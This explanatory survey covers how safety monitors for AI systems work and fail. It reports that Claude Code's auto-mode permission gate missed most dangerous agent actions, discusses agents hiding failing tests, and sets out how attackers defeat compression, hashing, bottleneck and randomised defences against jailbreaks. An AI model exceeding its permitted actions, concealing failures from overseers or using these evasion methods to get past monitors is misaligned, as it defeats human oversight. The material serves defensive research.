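In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests they had written. Each request had a clear purpose, such as cancelling a stale job, deleting old files or restarting a service, but was vague about what the agent could touch. For each one, they listed in advance what the agent was allowed to change. They then judged whether auto mode had been right to allow or block every action that changed something.

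Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Ji and colleagues emphasise that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so their figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work. It also combines dangerous actions that the monitor saw but failed to stop with edits to files inside the project folder, which Claude Code never showed the monitor.

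| Actions | Dangerous | Dangerous and allowed | Harmless | Harmless and blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the monitor | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits the monitor never received | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Of the 115 misses, 51 happened because Anthropic had assumed that edits inside a project were safe enough to skip, not because prose or tool results were hidden. In the test environment, some project files controlled the jobs and stored objects. The agent edited those files because the usual command wasn't available, not to avoid the monitor.

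Sending the edits to the monitor might not have helped much. If it had caught 29.7% of them, as it did with the other dangerous actions, it would have stopped about 15 more, and the overall miss rate would have fallen from 81% to about 70%.

The hidden inputs could explain at most the other 64 misses, and probably explain fewer. In one of the job tasks, the user asks the agent to cancel their stale job for ticket 4812. The agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but must leave job-dev-4812-s alone. A monitor that receives only the request and the command can't easily tell which job belongs to the user. The cluster's job list might have shown this, but the monitor doesn't see it because it is a tool result. Across the job tasks, auto mode missed 17 of 32 dangerous actions, two of which were file edits.

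Ji and colleagues suspect that the monitor judged actions by how sweeping they looked, without checking whether each target was permitted. It missed 94.4% of dangerous actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request was broadest. To check permission properly, the monitor would need information about the environment, which its design withholds. The explanation is plausible, but the intervals for the two rates overlap, and the pattern is much weaker within each kind of task. More importantly, the researchers never ran the monitor with the tool results included. Some of the 64 misses may be the same error that Anthropic found, where the monitor reads too much into what the user said.

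The monitor also blocked nearly a third of the harmless actions it judged, so lowering its threshold wouldn't have been an easy fix. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. With only one run per task, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The exact figures warrant caution because the researchers used simulated tools and had a Claude model decide which actions were dangerous, though a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. They also ran the test before Anthropic gave the monitor more information about repositories. That change might have helped with some of the branch deletions, but probably not with determining who owns a job.

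### When the agent's reasoning would help

The strongest argument for letting a monitor read an agent's reasoning is that the reasoning can reveal harmful aims of the agent's own. For example, an agent might delete a failing test from a software project because it decided the test was obsolete, or because it wants to hide that its own code doesn't work. The command is the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only actions can't tell them apart. Reading the reasoning would expose the harmful motive if the agent has written that it wants to hide the failure.

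So whether a monitor should see the agent's reasoning depends on which danger the designer is worried about. An overeager agent tends to excuse its action in its reasoning, while a deceptive agent may reveal there what it is really doing. Anthropic tuned its monitor for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and wrote at the time that it wasn't seeing agents pursue harmful aims of their own. Hiding the reasoning makes sense for that purpose, but the argument would be weaker for a company mainly worried about sabotage.

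A deceptive agent may not write its intentions down, so a monitor that reads its reasoning can miss them. Anthropic therefore regards monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions as complementary. A monitor of actions can catch an agent that conceals its reasoning, as long as the action breaks a rule, and a monitor of reasoning can catch an agent whose actions look innocent.

A designer could also let the agent's reasoning raise the monitor's suspicion but never lower it, as in the one-way malware detector of Incer and colleagues. The agent would then gain nothing by arguing that an action was safe, and an admission of bad intent would still count against it. This design would cause more false alarms, because careful agents often discuss dangers that they go on to avoid. For example, an agent might set off the monitor by writing "I could delete the whole folder, but that would be reckless."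 None of the variants that Anthropic describes works this way.

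## Compressing the input before the monitor reads it

A designer can compress a channel instead of dropping it, for instance by giving the monitor the photograph with fewer colours or at a lower resolution. Adversarial perturbations often consist of detail too fine for a person to notice, and a monitor shouldn't need such detail to recognise two bottles of cleaning product. Discarding it should therefore remove the attack and leave the picture usable.

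### What rounding does to a small change

One of the simplest methods is to round each colour value to fewer levels, which Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tested on image classifiers. For a value x between 0 and 1 and a target of i bits per value, they compute:

rounded value = round(x × (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

With 4 bits there are 16 levels. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, these are the multiples of 17.

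| Original value | Attacker's change | Original after rounding | Altered value after rounding | Change the monitor receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +4 | 102 | 102 | 0 |
| 105 | +4 | 102 | 102 | 0 |
| 110 | +4 | 102 | 119 | +17 |
| 100 | +12 | 102 | 119 | +17 |

Rounding removes the change in the first two rows. In the third, the original value was just below 110.5, the midpoint between two levels, so the same small change pushes it past the midpoint, and rounding makes the change about four times larger. The change in the last row is big enough to push the value past the midpoint from further away.

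If the original values are spread evenly between the levels, adding 4 pushes 4 values in every 17 over a midpoint, and each of those changes by 17 after rounding. The average change is 4/17 × 17 = 4, the same as without rounding. So if a monitor's score behaves like a weighted sum of millions of colour values, rounding doesn't reduce the average shift an attacker can produce. It does make the shift less predictable, which can make an attack fail if it would otherwise have only just succeeded.

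### Feature squeezing and JPEG

Xu, Evans and Qi tried up to eleven attacks on each of three sets of images. The attackers had full access to the classifier but didn't know the image would be compressed first. Besides rounding, the researchers tested median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours.

| Images | Compression | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
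|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | None | 99.4% | 13.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 levels | 99.3% | 62.7% |
| Small colour pictures | None | 94.8% | 2.3% |
| Small colour pictures | 16 levels | 93.1% | 44.8% |
| Small colour pictures | Median smoothing | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| Photographs | None | 69.7% | 2.8% |
| Photographs | 16 levels | 68.0% | 52.1% |
| Photographs | Median smoothing | 65.4% | 68.1% |

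(In the last row, accuracy is higher on attacked images than on clean ones because the attackers started only from images that the classifier got right.)

On the small colour pictures, rounding to 16 levels lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points and raises accuracy under attack by 42.5 points. At face value, rounding would therefore improve overall accuracy if more than about 4% of the pictures came from attackers like these.

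The results behind these averages varied widely between attacks. One attack changed nearly every pixel of a photograph by at most about 1 on the 255-point scale. After the pixel values were rounded to 16 levels, the classifier still got only 4% of these photographs right, compared with more than 80% for some other attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that the surviving attacks made larger changes overall. That fits the arithmetic above, since a tiny change to every pixel adds up to much the same total after rounding.

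They run the classifier on the original image and several compressed copies, and flag the image if the prediction for any copy differs too much from the prediction for the original. They don't recommend compression as a defence by itself. On the small colour pictures, this comparison caught 85% of successful attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.9%, and 62% when they tightened the threshold to bring false positives down to 1.3%. The second figure is more relevant to a monitor that has to keep its false-positive rate at 1% or below.

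Other researchers used JPEG, the usual format for photographs. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed it because JPEG already discards information that people don't notice and nearly every computer can apply it. *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (2018) compared several transformations and found that JPEG was the best or among the best in every setting it tested. But Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which even very heavy JPEG compression undid at most 30% of one simple attack's successes.

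### Attackers who account for the compression

Guo and colleagues proposed JPEG and related transformations as defences in 2018. In the same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which explains why many such defences had looked better than they were. White-box attackers usually use the gradient, the slope of the classifier's error, to work out how to change an image. The rounding in JPEG compression makes this slope zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't alter the rounded result. The attacker's search then gets stuck, and the classifier appears robust even though images that fool it still exist.

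Attackers can get around the compression step by using a smooth approximation of it when they calculate the slope. According to *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021), such approximations break most defences that transform the input. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, also describe these defences as largely ineffective against white-box attackers.

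There is also a simple geometric reason to expect compression to fail. Suppose an image has n independent components, such as pixels or the coarse and fine patterns that JPEG separates, and compression keeps m of them. Let s be the size of the attacker's change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all n components, the monitor receives a change of size:

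s × √(m/n)

If the attacker puts the whole change into the m components that survive compression, the monitor receives all of s. Compression therefore weakens an attack only when part of the change falls in the components it discards. It must leave the monitor some input to judge, and the attacker can alter whatever is left. *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* includes an attack of this kind, which changes only an image's coarse patterns.

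Restricting attackers to coarse patterns may force them to make more visible changes. Much of the research counts this as a success for the defence, since the altered image is supposed to look innocent to a person. Xu and colleagues, for example, tested their digit detector against an attack other researchers had designed to beat it. When any wrong label would do, the attack succeeded 68% of the time with no limit on how much it could change an image, but 1% of the time with a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They consider the second figure more realistic because the unlimited attack often produced unrecognisable or suspicious images.

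That argument is much weaker for a chat monitor. Normally no one looks at the picture before the monitor does, and a user seeking dangerous help can upload a very odd picture as long as the chat model still answers usefully. Xu and colleagues also appear to have searched for changes without the limit and then trimmed them to fit it. An attack designed to stay within the limit might have done better. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger attacks got past the detector with little visible distortion.

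### Keeping the compressor secret

Greenblatt's case for compressed images relies on attackers not knowing how the provider compresses them. Sitawarin and colleagues tested how much not knowing this hinders an attacker.

The attackers could submit images to a classifier and see only the label it returned. The researchers measured how much each attack had to change an image to fool the classifier, so a larger number means a weaker attack. A standard attack needed an average change of 3.7 without preprocessing and 28.5 when the system resized or compressed the image first. Running the attack for longer didn't eliminate the difference.

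The formula above accounts for much of this when the system crops or shrinks the image. The shrinking method keeps pixels at regular intervals and drops the rest. Here are the results for one of the attacks.

| What the system did first | Expected increase, √(n/m) | Change needed by an attacker who didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 3.6 |
| Cropped from 256 to 224 pixels across | 1.14 times | 4.2 |
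| Shrank from 1,024 to 224 pixels across | 4.57 times | 16.5 |

Multiplying 3.6 by the expected increases gives 4.1 and 16.5. The uninformed attacker's disadvantage is almost exactly the effort wasted on pixels the classifier never received.

The attacker's disadvantage doesn't last long. Sitawarin and colleagues found that an attacker could often identify a commonly used preprocessing step with a few hundred queries. An attack adapted to that step then worked about as well as if the system had not preprocessed the image. With cropping, for example, the change needed fell back to 3.6. The attacker has to identify the step only once and can use that knowledge on every later image. They also found that even the least efficient attack that used knowledge of the preprocessing beat every attack that didn't.

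A few hundred queries may still be a serious obstacle in a chat service that bans users. Suppose an attacker needs 300 queries, the monitor flags half of them, and the provider bans an account after five flagged requests. The attacker then needs 30 accounts. Attackers also can't always tell whether a refusal came from the monitor or the chat model, so they learn less from each query. An unusual compressor might also take longer to identify than a common one.

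But some attackers don't need to query the service. They can build an image that survives many kinds of preprocessing and hope that the provider uses one of them. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) did this for face recognition and reported that the attack worked better against every face detector tested, with about the same amount of visible noise. In *From Attack to Defense* (2024), basic compression and smoothing made most of the simple black-box attacks ineffective but hardly reduced the success of one.

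Greenblatt was right that attackers are weaker when they know less, but this only delays them, and the length of the delay depends mostly on how strictly the provider limits queries. There is little direct evidence from monitors, apart from the modest benefit of compression against the false-alarm attack by Shi and colleagues.

Shrinking images also generally makes query-based attacks easier, because smaller images give the attacker fewer directions to search. Once attackers know the size that the monitor uses, they can work directly at that size.

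### Perceptual hashing

Perceptual hashing takes compression close to its limit. It reduces a whole image to a short code, called a hash, that changes very little when someone resizes or recolours the image. Companies and governments have proposed using it on people's phones to find copies of known illegal images in encrypted messages. The system flags an image X if, for any image Xᵢ in its database:

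d(h(X), h(Xᵢ)) ≤ T

Here h computes the hash, d measures the distance between two hashes (usually the number of bits that differ), and T is the threshold. One common algorithm, pHash, shrinks the image to a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image, separates it into 1,024 coarse and fine patterns, and keeps one bit for each of 64 coarse ones.

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five such algorithms, using ordinary photographs in place of illegal ones. Their attacker could obtain the hash of any image but didn't know how the algorithm worked. For each algorithm, the attacker tried to alter 10,000 images so that they no longer matched their originals. Only one attempt failed across all five algorithms, and most of the altered images looked very similar to the originals.

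An operator could respond by accepting looser matches. Jain and colleagues estimated the effect on WhatsApp, where people shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017, if images were checked against a database of 100,000 illegal ones. These are their figures for pHash.

| Bits allowed to differ, out of 64 | Images wrongly flagged each day | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 million | 0.04% |
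| 10 | 104 million | 2.3% |
| 14 | 3.3 billion | 73% |

Even at the loosest setting, the attack changed every image enough that it no longer matched its original. With a larger database of 500,000 images, most of the altered images happened to match some other entry, and only 3.4% got through. But at that setting the system also flagged nearly three quarters of innocent pictures, which makes it useless.

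Jain and colleagues also considered having pHash keep a secret set of patterns, but doubted it would help. An attacker who can query the algorithm doesn't need to know which patterns it keeps. The standard patterns also carry the most important information, so replacing them would make ordinary matching less reliable.

This attacker had an advantage that a chat user lacks, because scanning on a phone reveals the hash itself and allows unlimited attempts. However, *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on phones, describes earlier attacks that worked with a limited number of queries against scanning on a company's servers. It adds that a change that defeats one hashing algorithm will probably defeat many others. Hashing may still catch people who share known images without altering them, but a provider can't rely on it against anyone who tries to avoid detection.

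### The information bottleneck

Rounding and hashing follow rules that somebody chose in advance. An information bottleneck leaves the choice of what to discard to training. Let X be the input, Y the correct verdict and Z the compressed version that the final judgement uses. Training looks for the Z that minimises:

I(X;Z) − β × I(Z;Y)

I(X;Z) is the mutual information between the input X and its compressed version Z, or the number of bits that Z reveals about X. I(Z;Y) is the number of bits that Z reveals about the correct verdict Y. The constant β sets how many bits about the input the designer will keep for each bit about the verdict, so a higher β means less compression.

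Suppose half of all exchanges are dangerous, so that the verdict amounts to one bit, and β is 5.

| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One clue that is right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.53 | −1.7 |
| One clue that is always right | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| The second clue and nine irrelevant bits | 10 | 1 | 5 |

The best option keeps the reliable clue and discards everything else, including nine bits that an attacker might have used. But the objective counts only bits, not how easily an attacker can change them, so an always-correct clue in a picture's fine detail scores better than a clue in its meaning that is correct 90% of the time.

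The review *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) lists resistance to adversarial attacks among the benefits of the information bottleneck method, and one study had found that bottleneck models could resist attacks better than adversarially trained ones without losing clean accuracy. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues then tested such models against stronger white-box attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021).

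The researchers first noticed that some results were too good. With handwritten digits, an attacker who can change each pixel by half of its full range can turn every image plain grey, which should reduce accuracy to chance, about 10% for ten digits. The bottleneck models scored well above that, so the attack must have missed changes that would have worked. The researchers then switched to a better attack with a smaller limit on pixel changes, and accuracy fell to zero as they restarted it from more and more random points.

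All the models scored above 90% on small colour pictures without an attack. Under the strongest combination of attacks, ordinary models scored 0% and the best bottleneck model scored 15.8%. Other bottleneck models scored lower, depending on the random numbers used to start their training. An adversarially trained model scored 45.8% in earlier work, but against a weaker attack.

The cause is similar to the problem with rounding. The models' error barely changed across much of the space around each image, so attacks that follow the slope of the error had little to guide them. Korshunova and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the models' robustness, and they call their own experiments inconclusive about whether a bottleneck improves robustness at all.

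They also built a small test with two clues. One was always right and hard to change, while the other was right 90% of the time and easy to change. An ideal bottleneck would use only the first, but the trained one used both, so an attacker could fool it by changing the second. They weren't sure why the trained one used both, but it could be because of the training procedure or the approximations needed to compute the objective.

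*IB-RAR* (2023) reports that an information bottleneck improves robustness, both alone and combined with adversarial training. A designer should still check that any such gain survives attacks that don't use gradients.

### Reducing text to what matters

Optimised text strings, like those that got past Llama Guard 3 Vision, often depend on their exact characters. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Neel Jain and colleagues, tests two ways of disturbing such strings. Paraphrasing has another model rewrite the prompt, and retokenisation splits its words into different pieces from those the model normally reads. Neither will probably do much about a harmful request that is merely worded indirectly, because a faithful paraphrase will be indirect too.

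IBProtector, a 2024 method, applies the bottleneck idea to prompts. It trains a small model to keep only the parts of a prompt that a chat model needs to respond properly.

JailMeter does something similar with answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, wanted to judge whether a jailbreak had really worked, meaning that the answer gave complete help with the original harmful question. Jailbreaks tend to fill answers with role-play, disclaimers and other material that confuses a judge. JailMeter splits the answer into small units of meaning and has a language model select those relevant to the question. Two more models score the selection for relevance and conciseness, both from 0 to 1, and combine the scores:

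quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

The selecting model revises its selection using their comments until the quality stops improving. A final judge then reads only the question and the selected evidence.

They tested it on 330 answers that GPT-4o-mini gave to jailbreak attempts, none containing an obvious refusal. The published precision and recall imply that 73 of the attempts worked and 257 did not, which gives the following rates.

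| What the final judge read | Successful jailbreaks recognised | Failed jailbreaks wrongly counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 55 of 73 (75%) | 22 of 257 (8.6%) |
| Evidence selected once | 61 of 73 (84%) | 18 of 257 (7.0%) |
| Evidence refined with feedback | 69 of 73 (95%) | 5 of 257 (1.9%) |

The judge improved on both measures, so a change of threshold can't explain the improvement. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can judge better with most of the text removed. It agrees with Anthropic's finding that its monitor for Claude Code did worse when the input included the agent's prose and tool results.

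JailMeter's approach may not carry over to a live monitor, because JailMeter receives the harmful question in plain words, while a live monitor has only whatever disguised version the user typed. A provider could instead have the selecting model look for anything relevant to a fixed list of dangers, but that is a harder task, and Huang and colleagues didn't test it. Repeating the selection several times would also delay every answer.

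There is also some doubt about whether withholding text caused the improvement. Huang and colleagues trained a single small model to imitate the whole process by reading the complete answer, writing out the evidence and then giving a verdict. It was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 97.3% for the full system and 87.9% for the judge that read the whole answer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making a judge identify the evidence before it decides. The small model had special training, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

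None of these tests included an attacker trying to fool the judge. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could fool it by planting misleading evidence or manipulating the selection. The selecting model still reads everything in the answer, including any instructions aimed at it, so it can fail in the same ways as a model that describes pictures for a text-only monitor.

### When the monitor's copy means something different

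Compression also creates a risk that doesn't depend on perturbations. If the chat model reads the original input and the monitor reads a compressed copy, an attacker can look for an input whose meaning changes when it is compressed. The monitor may then misclassify the exchange even if it classifies its copy correctly.

With images, this can happen through ordinary resizing. A system that shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels across by sampling keeps only about 5% of the pixels. Sitawarin and colleagues describe earlier research that exploited this to make images that looked like a completely different picture once shrunk. Averaging neighbouring pixels instead should make this harder, but *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most existing defences for the scaling step fail when the attacker also targets the model that reads the shrunken image.

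Less skilled users may be able to get a request past the monitor without such a trick. Cropping a picture from 256 to 224 pixels across removes 23% of its area, so the monitor wouldn't receive a request written along the edge. Heavy compression can also blur small print that the chat model reads easily at full resolution.

Compressing text can also remove information the monitor needs. If the answer warns "never mix these two products, because they produce a toxic gas", a careless selection might keep only the products and the gas, and the monitor would flag good safety advice. A paraphrase can instead cause the monitor to miss a harmful answer. Some attackers get the chat model to use innocent words for dangerous things, and a model that rewrites the answer in plain English may remove the odd phrasing that would have revealed the attack.

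As with picture descriptions, the most reliable remedy is to give the chat model the same reduced copy that the monitor reads. Light compression may barely affect the chat model's performance. In tests by Xu and colleagues, rounding colours to 32 levels reduced clean accuracy by 0.3 points on both the small pictures and the photographs. Heavier compression would make the service worse at reading documents and charts. Sharing the copy also doesn't remove perturbations in the detail that survives compression.

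If the chat model has to read the original, the provider can run the monitor on both versions and treat a large difference between the verdicts as suspicious, as Xu and colleagues do. This can catch some crude mismatches, and they give the example of an image in which every pixel is almost exactly mid-grey. The image looks blank to a person, but rounding each pixel to black or white can turn it into any picture the attacker chooses, and a classifier would probably give the two versions very different labels. The comparison fails if the monitor misjudges both versions in the same way, and running the monitor on the original exposes it again to the fine detail that compression was meant to remove.

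## Randomising what the monitor reads

Attackers can often identify a fixed compression method and adapt to it. If the system instead alters each input at random before the monitor reads it, attackers can still learn what kinds of alteration it uses, but they can't know which one their own input will get.

The system can add random noise, hide random parts of the input, or apply a random transformation such as a crop, a rotation or a paraphrase. A single random copy may lose something important, so the system usually makes several, has the monitor judge each one and combines the verdicts, often by majority vote. For the photograph of the two cleaning products, the monitor might judge 100 grainy copies and flag the exchange if it finds more than 50 of them dangerous. This takes about 100 times the computation of judging the photograph once.

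### Adding noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise to every colour value in an image and take the classifier's most common verdict on the noisy copies. This is called randomised smoothing. With colour values running from 0 to 1, they proved that an attacker can't change the verdict with any alteration smaller than:

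R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the size of the alteration, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. On a noisy copy, the classifier gives its most common verdict with probability p_A and its second most common with probability p_B. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

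If σ is 0.5 and a monitor labels 90% of the noisy copies dangerous and 10% harmless, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof relies on the noise being much larger than the attacker's change, so that most noisy copies of the altered picture could almost as easily have come from the original. With two possible verdicts, an alteration of size s can't reduce the 90% share below Φ(1.28 − s/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An alteration of 0.3 keeps the share at 75% or more, and one of 0.64 could bring it down to 50%. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it also applies to very large models.

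A radius of 0.64 is small because it covers the total change to the whole image. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, it allows a change of 163 to one colour value, or about 5 to each of 1,000 values. Attacks that people barely notice tend to change nearly every value. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 8 gives a total change of 12.2, 19 times the radius. The guarantee wouldn't cover an attack like the one that got 70% of harmful requests past Llama Guard 3 Vision.

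More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Noise (σ) | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% for alterations up to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% for alterations up to 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 12% for alterations up to 3.0 |

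A monitor that only has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" might lose less accuracy than a classifier with 1,000 classes. But smoothing guarantees only that the verdict will stay the same, so if the monitor misjudges the original picture, the verdict will stay wrong.

Cohen and colleagues used about 100,000 noisy copies to certify each ImageNet picture, which took 110 seconds. A verdict without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. However, the procedure gives no verdict when the vote among the copies is too close, which happened for 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause this by altering a picture until the vote is almost evenly split. The operator would therefore have to flag every undecided case and accept the extra false alarms.

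### Omitting random parts

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) hide most of an image's pixels at random. Their guarantee covers attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. They tested the method only on images, but the same calculation works for text.

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, the monitor receives k of them chosen at random, and the attacker has replaced r of the 200. The chance that the monitor receives at least one altered token is:

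Δ = 1 − C(200 − r, k) / C(200, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A sample that misses all the altered tokens is identical to the one the monitor would have received without the attack, so it gets the same verdict. The attack can therefore change at most a share Δ of the votes. If the correct verdict had more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes on the original answer, it keeps its majority.

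With 20 tokens shown and 3 altered, the fraction is (180 × 179 × 178) / (200 × 199 × 198) = 0.728. This makes Δ 27%, so the correct verdict needs 77% of the votes.

| Tokens shown | Tokens altered | Δ | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 27% | 77% |
| 20 | 6 | 47% | 97% |
| 20 | 10 | 66% | Impossible |
| 5 | 3 | 7% | 57% |
| 5 | 10 | 23% | 73% |
| 5 | 25 | 49% | 99% |

Showing the monitor 5 tokens can protect a majority vote against 10 changes, but showing it 20 cannot, because the correct verdict would then need 116% of the votes.

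An operator can get more protection by requiring less than a majority of votes to flag an answer. If 10% of the votes are enough, the monitor is certain to flag a dangerous answer that had more than 76% of the votes before the attacker altered 10 tokens, even with 20 tokens shown. But any harmless answer that gets 10% of the votes then causes a false alarm, and attackers can cause false alarms more easily.

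### How little a monitor can work with

The guarantee gets stronger as the monitor receives less of the input, until it receives too little to judge. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi found the best balance when the classifier received about 45 of the 784 pixels.

| Pixels shown, out of 784 | Accuracy on clean images | Changed pixels covered by the guarantee (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | No guarantee |
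| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

Showing the classifier only 45 pixels lowered its accuracy on the digits by about 2.4 points, from the 99.1% an ordinary classifier achieves. A black-box attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, compared with 9 for the ordinary classifier. Accuracy fell further on ImageNet, where a network shown 1,000 of about 50,000 pixels scored 61%, compared with 76% for the same type of network shown the whole picture. The median guarantee there covered changes to 16 pixels.

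Images of digits suit this method because nearby pixels carry much the same information. Text is less repetitive, and five tokens out of 200 will rarely support a sensible judgement. Suppose a monitor recognises danger whenever its sample includes at least one telltale token, such as the name of a precursor chemical. If each sample shows 20 tokens and 77% of the votes are needed, the answer must contain at least 14 telltale tokens. If each sample shows 5 and 73% are needed, the answer must contain at least 46, nearly a quarter of its length.

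Detailed instructions for making a weapon might come close to that. But safety advice can contain the same words, so a monitor that reacted to single words would often flag it.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the attacks that matter most for text. A user who gets the chat model to reword its whole answer may change nearly all 200 tokens, which is more than any setting in the table covers. Inserting one word near the beginning shifts every later word by one place, so a count that compares texts position by position could treat most of the answer as changed. The method is better suited to text where the attacker controls only a small part, such as one line a stranger has added to a long document.

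### Why random preprocessing often fails

Most random defences come without a guarantee, and researchers have broken many of them. The usual attack averages the slope of the classifier's error over many random versions of the image at each step, to find changes that work against the defence on average. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that attackers often don't need this averaging.

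Gao and colleagues attacked five published random defences for image classifiers. Earlier researchers had broken these defences by averaging over 10 to 1,000 random versions per step, but Gao and colleagues used only one per step and adjusted the number and size of the steps. These simpler attacks succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time. An attack with many small steps uses a new random version at each step, so it averages over the randomness anyway. An ordinary attack with 50 steps also succeeded every time against a defence that rotated each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction.

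More randomness makes the attack harder but the classifier less accurate. Developers usually respond by training the classifier on randomly altered pictures until the alterations no longer change its output. Gao and colleagues argue that this removes the protection, because a classifier unaffected by the random step behaves as if the step weren't there.

They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts single numbers. Suppose harmless inputs average −1 and dangerous ones average +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier calls positive numbers dangerous. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 to each input. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift any input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

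| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct verdicts that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random number added | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Random number added, classifier retrained | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many copies | 84% | 82% | 69% |

In the second row, the random number lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack from 69% to 61%. A larger share of its correct verdicts survived the attack, but it made many more mistakes before being attacked. Retraining and voting bring the classifier's accuracy back to where it started. Anyone testing a randomised monitor should therefore report its accuracy under attack as well as the share of attacks that succeed.

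Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with real pictures. They tested part of BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in a row. After they trained the classifier on transformed pictures, its accuracy on unattacked pictures rose above 90%, and attacks on it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Training classifiers to tolerate random noise also made attacks on them much more effective.

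Gao and colleagues' results don't contradict the proof by Cohen and colleagues, who also train their classifiers on noisy pictures. The proof covers small alterations, but the attackers in Gao and colleagues' tests could change every colour value by up to 8, which is far outside the guaranteed radius.

Gao and colleagues also accept that randomness hinders attackers who know little about the transformations and can make only a few queries. Their feedback is noisy, so they take longer to find an input that works consistently. They may still be able to work out which transformations the system uses and average over them on their own computers, unless the system keeps changing the set.

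### Random changes to prompts

The best-known random defence for language models is *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), designed to protect chat models from optimised strings of text. It makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each. The chat model answers every copy, a separate check decides whether each answer is harmful, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

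Changing 10% of an attack string's characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. Robey and colleagues also report that SmoothLLM resists an optimised attack adapted to it, but causes a small but noticeable drop in ordinary performance.

They calculated how often the defence should work by assuming that a string always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption and found that it rarely holds. Success falls off gradually as more characters change. For one attack on Llama 2, an older Meta chat model, they fitted this curve:

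success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

About 4% of attacks still succeed after six characters are changed, and changing more lowers the rate no further than 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume that once k characters have changed, an attack string fails with at least some set probability, such as 95%.

In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, the attacker's string makes up 100 of them, and SmoothLLM changes 24. On average, 10 of the changes fall in the string, and the chance of fewer than six is about 2.5%. The attack therefore fails on any one copy at least 93% of the time (0.975 × 0.95). By their formula, it fails on at least two copies out of three about 98% of the time.

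This calculation treats all strings as equally fragile. A 5% success rate could mean that every string works on one copy in 20, so voting stops nearly all of them, or that one string in 20 works on every copy, so adding copies wouldn't stop it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate the rate from averages over many strings, which can't distinguish the two cases. They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt, but an adaptive attacker would look for strings that survive random changes.

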